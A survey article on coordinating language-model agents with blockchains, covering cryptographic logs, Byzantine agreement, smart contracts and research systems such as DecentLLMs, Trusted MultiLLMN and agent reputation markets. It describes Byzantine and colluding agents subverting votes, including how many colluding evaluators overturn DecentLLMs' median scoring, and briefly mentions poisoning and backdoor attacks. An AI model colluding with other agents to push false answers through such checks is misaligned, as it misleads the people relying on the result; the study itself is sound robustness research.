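# Blockchain and ledger-based coordination of language-model agents

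## Ledgers, smart contracts and language-model agents: the background

In ledger-based coordination of language-model agents, AI programs that work together write their messages, votes, payments or actions to a shared record, or ledger, that makes later changes detectable. The ledger may be a blockchain, which many computers copy and keep consistent, or a simpler log that one party keeps and signs. Some designs add smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that count votes or release payments. The underlying cryptography and theory of unreliable computers date mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s. This work aimed to provide specific guarantees, which cover only some of the ways an agent can go wrong.

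### Agents and their harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent skills with different models, describes a loop in which the model receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call (such as reading a file or querying a web service), gets the result and reasons again until the task is done. The model acts on the outside world only through a surrounding program, the harness, which carries out the tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

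Besides passing calls along, the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may use and where its state is kept, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it routes messages between agents and logs every step. So the same software, under one operator's control, usually both carries out an agent's actions and writes the log of them.

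Several agents can divide up a task. For example, one drafts a plan, others criticise it, they vote, and an agent with the right credentials acts on the outcome. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey 197 works on the security of such systems. They define a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. They warn that agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. Truthful reports can lead a group to a false belief, and when agents share a model or a source of information, their agreement can make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

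### Why people propose ledgers for agents

If one company runs all the agents, it can coordinate them with its own software and keep the record in its own database. The proposals are meant for situations where no such coordinator exists. Suppose a freight company's agent tells a retailer's agent that a container holds 400 lamps, and the retailer's agent pays based on that claim. If the lamps are missing, neither company would want to rely on the other's log.

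In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) warn that the single owner of a ledger may lose it, leave out valid transactions or alter old ones. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem with agents: systems that combine several language models blur the lines of data ownership and accountability, which makes it hard to trace a leak to its source. The remedies they survey include blockchain-based management.

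Payment is a separate reason to use a blockchain. Anyone can open an account on a public blockchain by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, with no identity check, so a program can hold and send money without a bank.

### From a hash to a signed log

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of nearly any size into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, returns 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input produces a completely different digest. It is infeasible to recover an input from its digest or to find two inputs with the same digest. Yaga and colleagues estimate that finding such a pair by trial would take about 2^128 attempts, which would have taken the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, about 3.6 × 10^13 years. A retailer who keeps only the 32-byte digest of the freight message can therefore check years later that a copy of the message is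 unchanged.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The freight company keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature over the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't identify the signer, since a thief with the key could also produce valid signatures. A language model only emits text, so in practice the agent's harness, or a service connected to it, does the signing.

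Signatures protect messages one at a time, but they fix neither the order of the messages nor their number. For that a log keeper can use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before:

h(i) = H( entry(i), h(i−1) )

If someone changes entry 5, then h(5) changes, and with it h(6) and every later hash. The weak point is that the keeper can recompute the whole chain after an edit. The chain binds the keeper only if somebody else holds a recent hash. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta worked on this problem in 1991, as a way to time-stamp documents, and a company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Its solution to the weak point, which Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) illustrates with photographs, was to print the current hash in the *New York Times*. Anyone with an old newspaper could then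 expose a rewritten chain. (Publishing such a hash on a blockchain instead is known as anchoring.)

A long chain is slow to check, and a Merkle tree shortens the work. The log keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single root hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to the batch, the keeper supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. For a batch of about a million entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, also uses Merkle trees to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. However, according to the system's specification, IETF's *RFC 9162*, a misbehaving log can defeat the audit by showing inconsistent views of itself to different clients, which is called equivocation. Hashing inside one log cannot prevent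 this, so the clients have to compare what they received.

### Agreement among computers that do not trust one another

The natural response to equivocation is a replicated log. Several owners each keep a copy and add an entry only when they agree on it. Agreement is difficult because some of the owners' machines may send false messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem through a story about a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, including sending different messages to different people, and engineers have since called participants that can behave this way Byzantine.

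With three generals and unsigned messages, one traitor can defeat any method of reaching agreement. Lieutenant 1 might hear "attack" from the commander, then hear from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of them is lying, because he receives the same messages in either case. The paper uses this case to prove that coping with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. Signatures seem to remove this limit. If a commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, they can detect the betrayal by comparing orders, and the paper's signed protocol works for any number of traitors.

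That protocol, however, must detect missing messages, which requires a known limit on delivery time, and the internet has no such limit. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks where a limit exists but is unknown, or where it holds only after some unknown time. They proved that agreement among n participants, f of them Byzantine, is possible in such networks only if n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures. If there is no limit at all, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one participant may crash.

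The 3f + 1 comes from counting votes. Since f of the n participants may stay silent, the protocol has to proceed with a quorum of n − f votes. Any two quorums overlap in at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f participants. Up to f of those may be faulty and vote for two different values. The overlap is sure to contain at least one honest participant, who votes only once, if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty participant, and a group of ten can tolerate three.

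Byzantine agreement gives honest participants the same value, which need not be true. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not push the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they left that condition informal because formalising it would mean defining a bad plan. They noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution can only make every processor use the same one. Later definitions have the same limit. The validity condition in *Frugal Byzantine Computing* (2021) requires only that, when no participant is faulty, the decision be some participant's input. Dwork and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which participants who all start with the same value must decide on it. If every agent starts with the same wrong answer, a protocol that meets this condition must return that answer.

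A mistaken agent can be treated as Byzantine, since arbitrary behaviour includes honest error, and a vote can outweigh a few mistaken agents. But the theory assumes a limit, f, on the number of faulty agents. It does not make errors rare or independent, and five agents built on one model may well misread the same packing list in the same way.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a replicated log that groups its entries into blocks. Each block's header contains the hash of the previous header and a hash of the block's own contents, often a Merkle root. On a public, or permissionless, chain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone may publish blocks. Because one participant can create any number of identities, these networks weight participants by a costly resource, either computing power (proof of work) or deposited money (proof of stake), instead of giving each identity one vote.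 On a permissioned chain, only authorised members publish blocks. Yaga and colleagues describe this as an option for organisations that want to work together but "may not fully trust one another". A permissioned chain is usually faster and cheaper, and its members know whom they could sue for misconduct. However, the consortium can also agree to replace old blocks.

Public chains can be changed too, since anyone with more than half of the block-producing power can rewrite recent history. Finality is the point after which a block counts as irreversible. Bitcoin has no such point, though confidence in a block grows as more blocks are added after it. Some other protocols finalise every block but stop if more than a third of the participants drop out. Ethereum keeps producing blocks in bad conditions and finalises them when it can. In May 2023, participation fell from over 99% to around 40% for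 about an hour, and transactions continued without finality. Benjamin Edgington recounts the episode in *Part 2* of eth2book, an online manual on Ethereum, and adds that finality is never absolute, because a large enough majority can always install software that reverts final blocks.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold funds and pay them out when its conditions are met, with no person approving the payment. Every computer that executes the contract must reach the same result from the same input, so an ordinary contract cannot look up a web page or query a language model. Instead, a service known as an oracle has to supply outside facts as data in a transaction, and the contract acts on whatever data it receives.

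Ethereum measures the computation and storage a transaction uses in gas, which the sender pays for, so more complex transactions use more gas. The whole network repeats this work, which makes capacity on the main chain, or layer 1, scarce. A layer 2 is a cheaper, separate chain that executes transactions and settles them on layer 1 in batches. One common type, the optimistic rollup, presumes a batch is valid unless somebody challenges it. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Ethereum's Layer 1 and Layer 2* notes that disputes can delay finality.

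### Five things that can go wrong with a message

Take the freight agent's message again: "the container holds 400 lamps." It can fail in five ways.

- Someone edits it later, changing 400 to 40 in the record after the dispute has begun.
- Someone forges it, sending it under the freight agent's name.
- The freight agent equivocates, and tells the retailer 400 and the insurer 40.
- Someone leaves it out, so that the record lacks the message or the correction that followed it.
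- The message is authentic and wrong. The agent did send it, nobody touched it, and the container holds 40 lamps because the model misread the packing list.

| Failure | Signature | Hash chain | Replicated consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited later | Exposes edits by anyone without the key | Exposes edits if an outsider holds a later hash | Honest copies keep the original, within the fault bound |
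| Forged | Exposes it while the key stays secret | No help | Only by checking signatures |
| Different versions | Two signed versions are proof, once recipients compare them | Exposes it once recipients compare hashes | Prevents two accepted versions of one entry, within the fault bound |
| Left out | No help | Exposes removal of an entry already in the chain, if an outsider holds a later hash | Resists exclusion of a submitted entry; no help if nobody submitted it |
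| Authentic and wrong | No help | No help | No help |

Omission needs the most care because it can happen either before or after an entry is submitted. A blockchain should eventually include a submitted entry, a property called liveness, which Boneh (2025) describes as "no censorship" in *Ethereum*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Liveness can fail if enough block producers collude to ignore a particular user. An event that the harness never submitted is harder to detect because it leaves no gap in the chain. To find it, an investigator needs a record from elsewhere, such as the bank's own entry for a payment missing from the agent's log.

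None of the three techniques helps against a message that is authentic but wrong. The signature verifies, the chain is intact, every computer holds the same false number, and a smart contract triggered by that number pays out. The record is still evidence that a message signed with the freight company's key gave the figure as 400, which may settle who bears the loss, but it does not bring the money back. A correction on a blockchain is normally a new entry added after the old one, and returning a payment from someone else's account requires a transaction signed with that person's key.

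## Agents that vote on answers and record the vote on a blockchain

Signatures and hashes don't protect against a message that is authentic but wrong, so several research groups have added a vote. They ask several agents the same question, have agents judge the answers, and record the result on a blockchain. The vote may filter out a wrong answer, while the ledger preserves the result whether it is right or wrong. Published tests rarely separate these two effects. The approach has a precursor in robotics, where the agents only had to report the colour of floor tiles.

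### Robot swarms that vote through a smart contract

*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) simulated 20 small robots that had to agree on whether black or white tiles were more common on a floor of 400. Each robot wandered the floor, formed an opinion and exchanged opinions with robots within 50 centimetres. In the older method used for comparison, a robot then copied the opinion of a random neighbour or of the majority of its neighbours. In the blockchain version, every robot kept a copy of a private Ethereum chain, and a smart contract collected the votes, applied the same copying rules and gave each robot its new opinion.

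Some of the robots were Byzantine and always voted for black, the minority colour, while reporting perfect confidence. The contract stored the opinion it had last given each robot, so it could blacklist any robot whose vote didn't match that opinion. With this check, the swarm chose the right colour more often than chance for almost every number of Byzantine robots up to nine. The older method fell below chance with only a few Byzantine robots.

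The check failed under a third copying rule, in which a robot adopts another's opinion only if the other reports higher confidence. A Byzantine robot that always reports perfect confidence never has to change its opinion under this rule. Its stored opinion stays black and its votes match that opinion, so the contract does not blacklist it, because it detects only robots that contradict their own record.

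Five years later, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo moved to physical robots, using up to 24 of them, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. This time the swarm had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25%, and each robot had to pay the contract 40 tokens to submit an estimate. Once the contract had received as many estimates as there were robots, it rejected those too far from the swarm's current average and computed a new average from the rest. Robots whose estimates were accepted got their 40 tokens back and an equal share of the tokens paid for the rejected estimates. If the contract rejected three estimates out of 16, for instance, the other 13 robots earned about 9.2 tokens each. A robot that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer submit any.

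The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points when nine of 24 robots always reported 0% white tiles. A plain average of all the readings got steadily worse as the number of Byzantine robots grew. In one long simulated run, the rule also left two honest robots with far fewer tokens than the other honest robots, because they sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor.

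This arithmetic works because all the robots measure the same quantity. Honest errors scatter around the true value, so averaging cancels much of the noise, and a report far from the average is probably faulty. Every computer that runs a smart contract must do its calculations exactly, which is possible with sums like these.

Free text is much harder to handle this way. Paragraphs can't be averaged, and two answers to a legal question can share nearly all their words but reach opposite conclusions. In the systems below, another language model judges which answers agree and which is better. An ordinary smart contract cannot call a language model, so the judging happens off the chain. An answer's distance from the group is also a poor measure of its quality, because on a hard question the one agent that disagrees may be right, and the swarm's rule would still take its tokens.

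### BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN: voting on a leader's answer

BlockAgents, a framework that Chen, Li and colleagues presented in 2024, applied the idea to language models with an agreement procedure called Proof-of-Thought. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes the procedure. Some agents are workers, who propose answers, and the others are evaluators. The evaluators also act as miners, meaning they compete to publish the next block. Once the workers have submitted their answers, the evaluators try to build a block containing their assessments and the associated rewards. The first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds, and it joins the chain if a majority supports it. If the leader has no majority after a preset number of rounds, the procedure restarts with a new leader.

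Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, say that BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5%. Poisoning attacks feed a system corrupted material, and backdoor attacks use a hidden trigger to make a model misbehave. These figures are weak evidence about voting for two reasons. Luo and colleagues give neither the number of attackers nor a baseline. They also describe BlockAgents as a way to protect the training of models, whereas Jo describes a system in which trained models solve tasks together.

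Luo and colleagues' own system, Trusted MultiLLMN, gives some models more votes than others. Its procedure resembles HotStuff, a protocol for Byzantine agreement in which a leader collects votes and combines them into one short proof. A round goes as follows:

1. A user sends a question to one of the models, which becomes the leader. It writes an answer and sends the question and the answer, encrypted, to the other models.
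2. Each of the others writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it rates its own answer higher and 1 otherwise, and returns the vote with its answer.
3. The leader adds up the weights of the models that voted 1, including its own. If the total exceeds two-thirds, it produces a proof that the vote succeeded.
4. The others check this proof and send confirmations.
5. When the confirmations also exceed two-thirds of the weight, the leader packages the answer with its hash and a timestamp in a block and adds the block to its chain.

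(To save time, only one model from each cluster of models takes part in the vote. The rest receive the result.)

The weight that model i gives to model j combines two shares:

W(i,j) = α · A(i,j) + β · B(i,j), with α + β = 1

A is j's share of the total score for answer quality, and B is its share of the total score for trustworthiness. After each round, the leader can adjust the weights based on the answers and votes it received. To set the starting values of A, Luo and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to score ten models. Qwen 2.5 had the highest average, 88.7 out of 100, and SparkDesk had the lowest, 77.6. After standardisation, these scores became weights of 0.206 and 0.027, so a gap of 11 points made Qwen 2.5's vote count more than seven times as much as SparkDesk's.

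These uneven weights change how many faults the group can tolerate. Ten equal voters with a two-thirds rule can lose any three members and still decide. On quality weight alone, the two highest-rated models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, hold 38% of the vote, so the other eight cannot reach two-thirds without at least one of them. Luo and colleagues' proofs of correctness assume that at most f of 3f + 1 models are faulty and that the faulty models hold no more than f equal shares of the vote. The second assumption may not be true when the weights differ.

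Luo and colleagues report gains in security, which they define as the consensus success rate, the probability that the leader's answer wins more than two-thirds of the weight. This rate measures how often the group endorses its leader, so it would also rise if the models became more willing to approve false answers. The simulations drew trust scores at random from a normal distribution, so they do not show whether the system can recognise a model that deserves less trust.

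### DecentLLMs: scoring every answer

Jo raises two objections to voting on a leader's answer. If several leaders in a row are bad, the group has to start again each time, which is slow when every attempt requires new calls to language models. A mediocre answer can also win, because the agents vote on only one answer and most of them may have produced worse ones. Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader.

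A user sends a question to all the workers, who answer in parallel without consulting each other. They send their answers to the evaluators by reliable broadcast, a procedure that prevents a worker from giving different answers to different evaluators. Each evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria:

- whether it contradicts known facts
- whether it invents facts
- whether it follows the instructions
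- whether it fits the context
- whether its logic holds

The five numbers form a vector. The evaluators exchange their vectors, again by reliable broadcast, and each one combines the vectors for answer i with a geometric median:

s(i) = the point z that minimises ‖z − A(i,1)‖ + ‖z − A(i,2)‖ + … + ‖z − A(i,n)‖

Here A(i,k) is evaluator k's vector for answer i, and the double bars mean Euclidean distance. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. With a single criterion, it is the ordinary median. An extreme score can shift an average by any amount but has only a limited effect on a median. All honest evaluators send the user the same answer, the one with the highest combined score.

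Jo tested the system on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, using open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters as workers. DecentLLMs answered 71 questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. Jo estimated the two voting scores by ranking the workers' answers and assuming that the leader had proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, without running BlockAgents or Trusted MultiLLMN. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. A real leader would often have proposed a better answer, so the scores of 64 and 50 probably understate how well leader-based voting can perform.

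The evaluators, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were stronger models than the workers. Jo does not report how many of the 100 questions one evaluator would have answered correctly alone, so it is hard to tell whether the group did better than a single evaluator would have.

The consensus phase took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. In the simulated leader-based protocols, the time grew almost linearly with that number. The simulation assumed the worst case, in which Byzantine leaders come one after another.

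Jo also publishes every score for one question, which had ten answers. Eight of the nine evaluators were honest. The ninth gave full marks to a Byzantine worker, whose answer had been tampered with, and zero to every other worker. A correct answer won with 88.2 points out of 100, but a wrong answer got 83.0. Another correct answer got only 55.6, with the honest evaluators' scores ranging from 19 to 100. Jo concludes that evaluators need to score more reliably.

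Jo then added more colluding evaluators to this example. Alongside the eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer with six colluders but chose the Byzantine answer with seven. In the published scores, the honest evaluators gave the winning answer 710 points in total and the Byzantine answer 181. If the system had simply added up the scores, five colluders would have raised the Byzantine answer to 681, and a sixth would have raised it to 781, enough to win. The geometric median therefore withstood one more colluder than simple addition would have in this example.

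The method fails with seven colluders even though eight of the 15 evaluators are honest, probably because every evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own vector with the same force. The seven colluders submit identical scores and so pull in the same direction, while the eight honest evaluators disagree about the five criteria, so their pulls partly cancel. An ordinary median of the total scores would have avoided the failure in this instance, giving 66 points to each of the two leading correct answers and 39 to the Byzantine one. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) criticise the method more generally as brittle when scores vary widely. Jo also acknowledges this weakness and suggests that evaluators could debate to bring their scores closer together.

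### Deliberation until everyone agrees

*Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) proposes unanimous agreement instead of majority voting for decisions such as court verdicts and the approval of drug trials on people. Each computer in a blockchain network runs its own language model. Each model first answers alone, then sees its own previous answer and those of the others, and may revise. The discussion ends after a fixed number of turns. If the models all agree, the network stores the whole debate in a block; otherwise it adds an empty block.

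Three agents with two turns of discussion took 2 minutes 33 seconds on school mathematics problems, and five agents with three turns took 5 minutes 32 seconds. Generating text accounted for most of that time. Accuracy rose from turn to turn for a model with 70 billion parameters, but levelled off or fell for one with 13 billion. Pokharel and colleagues say this is because the smaller model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

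Requiring unanimity lets a single malicious member block every decision, whereas a seven-member group with a quorum of five can still decide when two members refuse to cooperate. Pokharel and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem by requiring agreement only among the honest agents, but in a running network it is not known which agents are honest. Their remedy for a deadlocked debate is to start again with a different set of agents.

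### What the chain contributed

The designs use their ledgers at different moments, and the tests compare them with different alternatives.

| Design | Role of the ledger | Comparison without a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Robot swarm, 2018 | A contract collects the votes and assigns opinions | The same copying rules, but also without the blacklist |
| Robot swarm, 2023 | A contract filters and averages the estimates | A plain average, also without the filter |
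| Trusted MultiLLMN | Stores the answer after two rounds of voting | A centralised group, also without the vote |
| DecentLLMs | Stores the answers and scores after the choice; the latest block's hash breaks ties | None |
| Deliberation to unanimity | Stores the debate after agreement | Published results of two other debate methods, which used larger models |

None of these tests measures the effect of the blockchain separately. That would require running one protocol twice with the same agents, scoring and attackers, recording the results once on a blockchain and once in an ordinary database. Luo and colleagues' 15 volunteers preferred Trusted MultiLLMN's answers to those of a group of models "without blockchain consensus", but that group also lacked the weighted vote and was open to malicious models, so any of these differences could explain the preference. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues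 removed the clustering and the weights one at a time, but never the blockchain. Pokharel and colleagues compared their network's 80% accuracy on school mathematics with published figures for two debate methods that use no blockchain, but those methods also used different procedures and ran on larger models.

The 2018 robot simulation comes closest, in its runs without Byzantine robots, where the blacklist had no attackers to exclude. In those runs, the swarm with a blockchain performed about as well as the swarm without one. The blockchain swarm was slower under the confidence rule, and less accurate at almost every difficulty level when robots copied a random neighbour. Its messages were about 160 bytes instead of two or four. This would be expected if the protection came from the rule for rejecting votes and the chain only ran that rule.

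Lee and colleagues tested a consensus method that uses no ledger. In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the answers it receives, drops a few of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. They compared this with an earlier method that trusts each agent's self-reported confidence. In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents had all the answers right before they talked. After six rounds, their majority was right on 93.3% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10% under the earlier method. The difference came entirely from the rule for weighing other agents' answers. Even with the better rule, the honest agents did slightly worse than if they had kept their original answers.

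The case for a blockchain is stronger in the robot swarm. Strobel and colleagues argue that robots that don't trust each other need every part of one: signatures, a consensus protocol, a shared database, and smart contracts if the swarm is to compute anything together. Their robots had no server and connected only occasionally, when within ten centimetres of each other. They needed somewhere to keep a shared count, and their tokens would have been worthless if a robot could spend the same one twice. If most of the swarm were lost, an investigator could recover the full log from a single surviving robot.

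In DecentLLMs, reliable broadcast already ensures that all evaluators work from the same answers and scores. Each evaluator sends the user the winning answer before writing to the chain. The chain affects the choice only in a tie, when the evaluators hash each tied answer together with the latest block's hash and choose the one with the largest result.

The blockchain entry adds a lasting record of the question, the answers, the scores and the signatures. Jo suggests later using this record to change the membership of the groups, which would make it a form of reputation kept between tasks. It would also help in a dispute, because anyone could find the signed scores of an evaluator that gave full marks to an answer full of advertisements. A signed log could serve the same purposes if the users trusted whoever kept it, or if enough evaluators kept their own copies.

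### Seven agents with the same false belief

Suppose seven companies with an interest in the freight shipment each run an agent, and the agents vote on how many lamps the container holds. By the 3f + 1 rule, the group can tolerate two Byzantine members, and its quorum is five.

The container holds 40 lamps. The packing list is a poor scan that shows "40.0", and the five honest agents, which all run on the same model, read it as 400. One of them leads the round and proposes 400. The other four sign the proposal because it matches their own readings. Together with the leader's signature, this makes five, which is a quorum. The remaining two agents can't change the outcome, whether they vote no, stay silent or send contradictory messages. The ledger records 400, which triggers a smart contract to release the payment.

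The protocol has worked correctly. Under the stricter validity condition that Dwork and colleagues use, it could not even have returned another number.

Lee and colleagues classify agents that misread a document as faulty rather than honest. They divide Byzantine agents into adversarial ones, which break the protocol, and faulty ones, which follow it but give wrong answers. By that definition, the group had at least five faults and a tolerance of two, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. This is a reasonable way to keep the theory consistent, but it doesn't help anyone running the system, because the guarantee now depends on how many agents are wrong about the question, which is what the vote was meant to find out.

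Voting helps when errors are independent. If each of seven agents independently misreads one list in ten, the chance that five or more misread the same list is roughly 1 in 5,700, and they would also have to arrive at the same wrong number. If all seven misread the same lists because they share a model and a scan, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with a single agent. Malicious agents reduce the number of honest mistakes needed. Two Byzantine agents voting for 400 can get it recorded if three honest agents mistakenly vote for it too.

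The more elaborate designs would not correct this group's error. In Trusted MultiLLMN, an agent votes against the leader only if it prefers its own answer, and here the answers are identical. DecentLLMs picks the highest-scoring answer and sets no minimum score, so if every worker answers 400, it picks 400. An evaluator with better evidence, such as the warehouse's count, could give the answers low scores but could not replace them. Adding different models, or an agent that can consult the warehouse, would improve accuracy more than adding copies of the same agent.

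If someone later opens the container, the group can add a correction to the ledger, but the correction also needs five votes, and agents that still rely on the scan will reject it.

### Groups that never decide

The seven agents at least reached a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can do so on a task where no answer is better than any other. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents each proposed a number, gave a reason and read the others' proposals. They then voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop. A group succeeded if all honest agents finished on the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. A game with no decision after 50 rounds counted as a failure.

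Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 trials in which every agent was honest, and only 41.6% succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. When the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, though none were, the success rate of the larger model tested fell from 75.4% to 59.1%. Success became rarer still when between one and four Byzantine agents were added to groups of eight honest ones. In most failures the groups ran out of time, and they seldom settled on a bad value.

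The models were small, and success depended heavily on size. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 15.8% of runs, and the 14-billion version in 67.4%. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The experiment also used only one kind of malicious behaviour, and its Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message.

A few lines of ordinary code would solve the version of this game with only honest agents in a single round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The groups failed because the models had to notice that they agreed and then vote to stop. This is a reason to let conventional software count the votes and decide when to stop, as the blockchain designs mostly do. But language models still cast the votes in those designs, and no consensus protocol can make up the shortfall if too few of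 them approve an answer.

The designs differ in what they do when agents fail to agree. BlockAgents tries another leader. DecentLLMs avoids the problem by always returning its top-scoring answer, however poor. Pokharel and colleagues' network adds an empty block, and because blocks keep coming whether or not the agents agree, they count this as proof of liveness. This shows that the chain will keep growing, but not that the agents will reach a decision, since a network could add empty blocks forever without answering a question. The empty block also omits the arguments from the failed debate, which a person asked to settle the matter would probably want to read.

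## Agent registries, task markets and reputation scores kept by smart contracts

In an open market, where the agents belong to strangers, a buyer has to find a suitable agent and guess how well it will work. Several designs help by putting a list of agents and their past ratings on a blockchain. (Trusted MultiLLMN's vote weights are also a kind of reputation, but they count only inside one group.) The ledger keeps each rating as the reviewer gave it, but doesn't show whether the reviewer was a real customer or judged the work correctly.

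### A task market run by contracts

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects agents running GPT-4 to contracts written in Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum. To register, an agent generates a pair of keys and sends the contract its public key, its role and a list of its skills. The contract rejects an address that has already registered, but one owner can create many addresses. The contract also doesn't verify that an agent has the skills it lists.

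When someone posts a task, a language model works out which skills it needs. The contract then scores each agent i for task j:

S(i,j) = λ₁ · C(i,j) + λ₂ · ρ(i) − λ₃ · ℓ(i)

C is the agent's average rating, from 0 to 1, on the skills the task needs. ρ is its reputation, also from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the number of tasks it already has. The λs set the weight of each term. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities, π(i,j), proportional to exp S(i,j). The algorithm always assigns the task to the agent with the highest probability, although Qi and colleagues say that the formula gives lower-scoring agents an occasional chance.

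An agent bids only if it expects to gain:

U(i,j) = π(i,j) · R(j) − β · ℓ(i) − γ · M(i,j)

R is the reward, and β and γ set the penalties for being busy and for being badly suited to the task. Qi and colleagues describe M as the number of required skills the agent lacks, but as written it also counts skills the agent has but the task doesn't need. An agent with six skills gets a mismatch of four on a task that needs only two of them, while a specialist with just those two gets zero.

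Qi and colleagues argue that this penalty leaves agents no reason to exaggerate their skills. But M starts from the skills an agent declares, so a false claim lowers the penalty until the agent does some work badly and somebody scores it.

After each task, the contract updates the agent's reputation:

new ρ = λ · old ρ + (1 − λ) · P, where P = α · q + (1 − α) · (1 − d)

Here q is the quality of the work and d is the time taken as a share of the deadline. If λ is 0.8, a perfect score raises a reputation from 0.5 to 0.6. A similar rule updates each skill rating. Anyone can check this arithmetic on the chain, along with the signatures and the log of each step. But the contract receives P already calculated, from an automated test or from whoever posted the task. Qi and colleagues call the updates "irrevocable", so a mistaken score can't be removed, though its weight shrinks with each new task.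 With λ at 0.8, it counts for 20% of the agent's reputation at first and about 2% after ten more tasks.

### What fifty simulated rounds can show

Qi and colleagues simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds, with five household tasks in each round, such as putting a mug on a table. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last, and average quality rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Agents also bid more selectively over time, on 55% of tasks by round 40 compared with 92% at the start.

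A simulator decided at random whether each task succeeded, with a probability that rose with the agent's skill match and fell with its workload, so these figures don't measure GPT-4's work. The matching score also rewards skill match and low workload, so it was bound to pick agents that were more likely to succeed. The simulation shows that the contracts run and that the rules work together, but Qi and colleagues did not test them against random assignment. The framework also assumes cooperative agents, so the simulation doesn't show whether the rules deter dishonest ones.

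The reputations are also hard to reconcile with the update rule. Every agent started at 0.5, and the rule pulls each reputation towards the agent's recent scores. Those scores averaged 0.82, yet the mean reputation ended at 0.488 and the highest at 0.558. Qi and colleagues suggest that the agents behaved alike and shared the work evenly. That could explain why the reputations were close together, but not why they were so low.

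*LLM-Net* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses written reviews instead of scores. Agents that have worked on a question together write short reviews of one another, which are stored on a blockchain, and a coordinating model reads them before it picks the next team. A written review can explain why an agent did badly. The design depends on an unchangeable record, which the blockchain supplies. It also makes three assumptions that the blockchain does not guarantee: that an answer's quality depends on who worked on it, that agents value their long-term reputation over quick gains, and that they can tell good answers from bad.

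Chong and colleagues tested this on one question: what is the smallest prime number after 60? They prompted three agents to act with intelligence levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. All three agreed on 61, and the coordinator dropped the 0.1 agent from the next query. In the run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that agent had been right from the start, yet one reviewer described its work as "matching intelligence level 0.1". The reviewers may therefore have repeated the assigned levels instead of judging the work.

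### ERC-8004: three public registries

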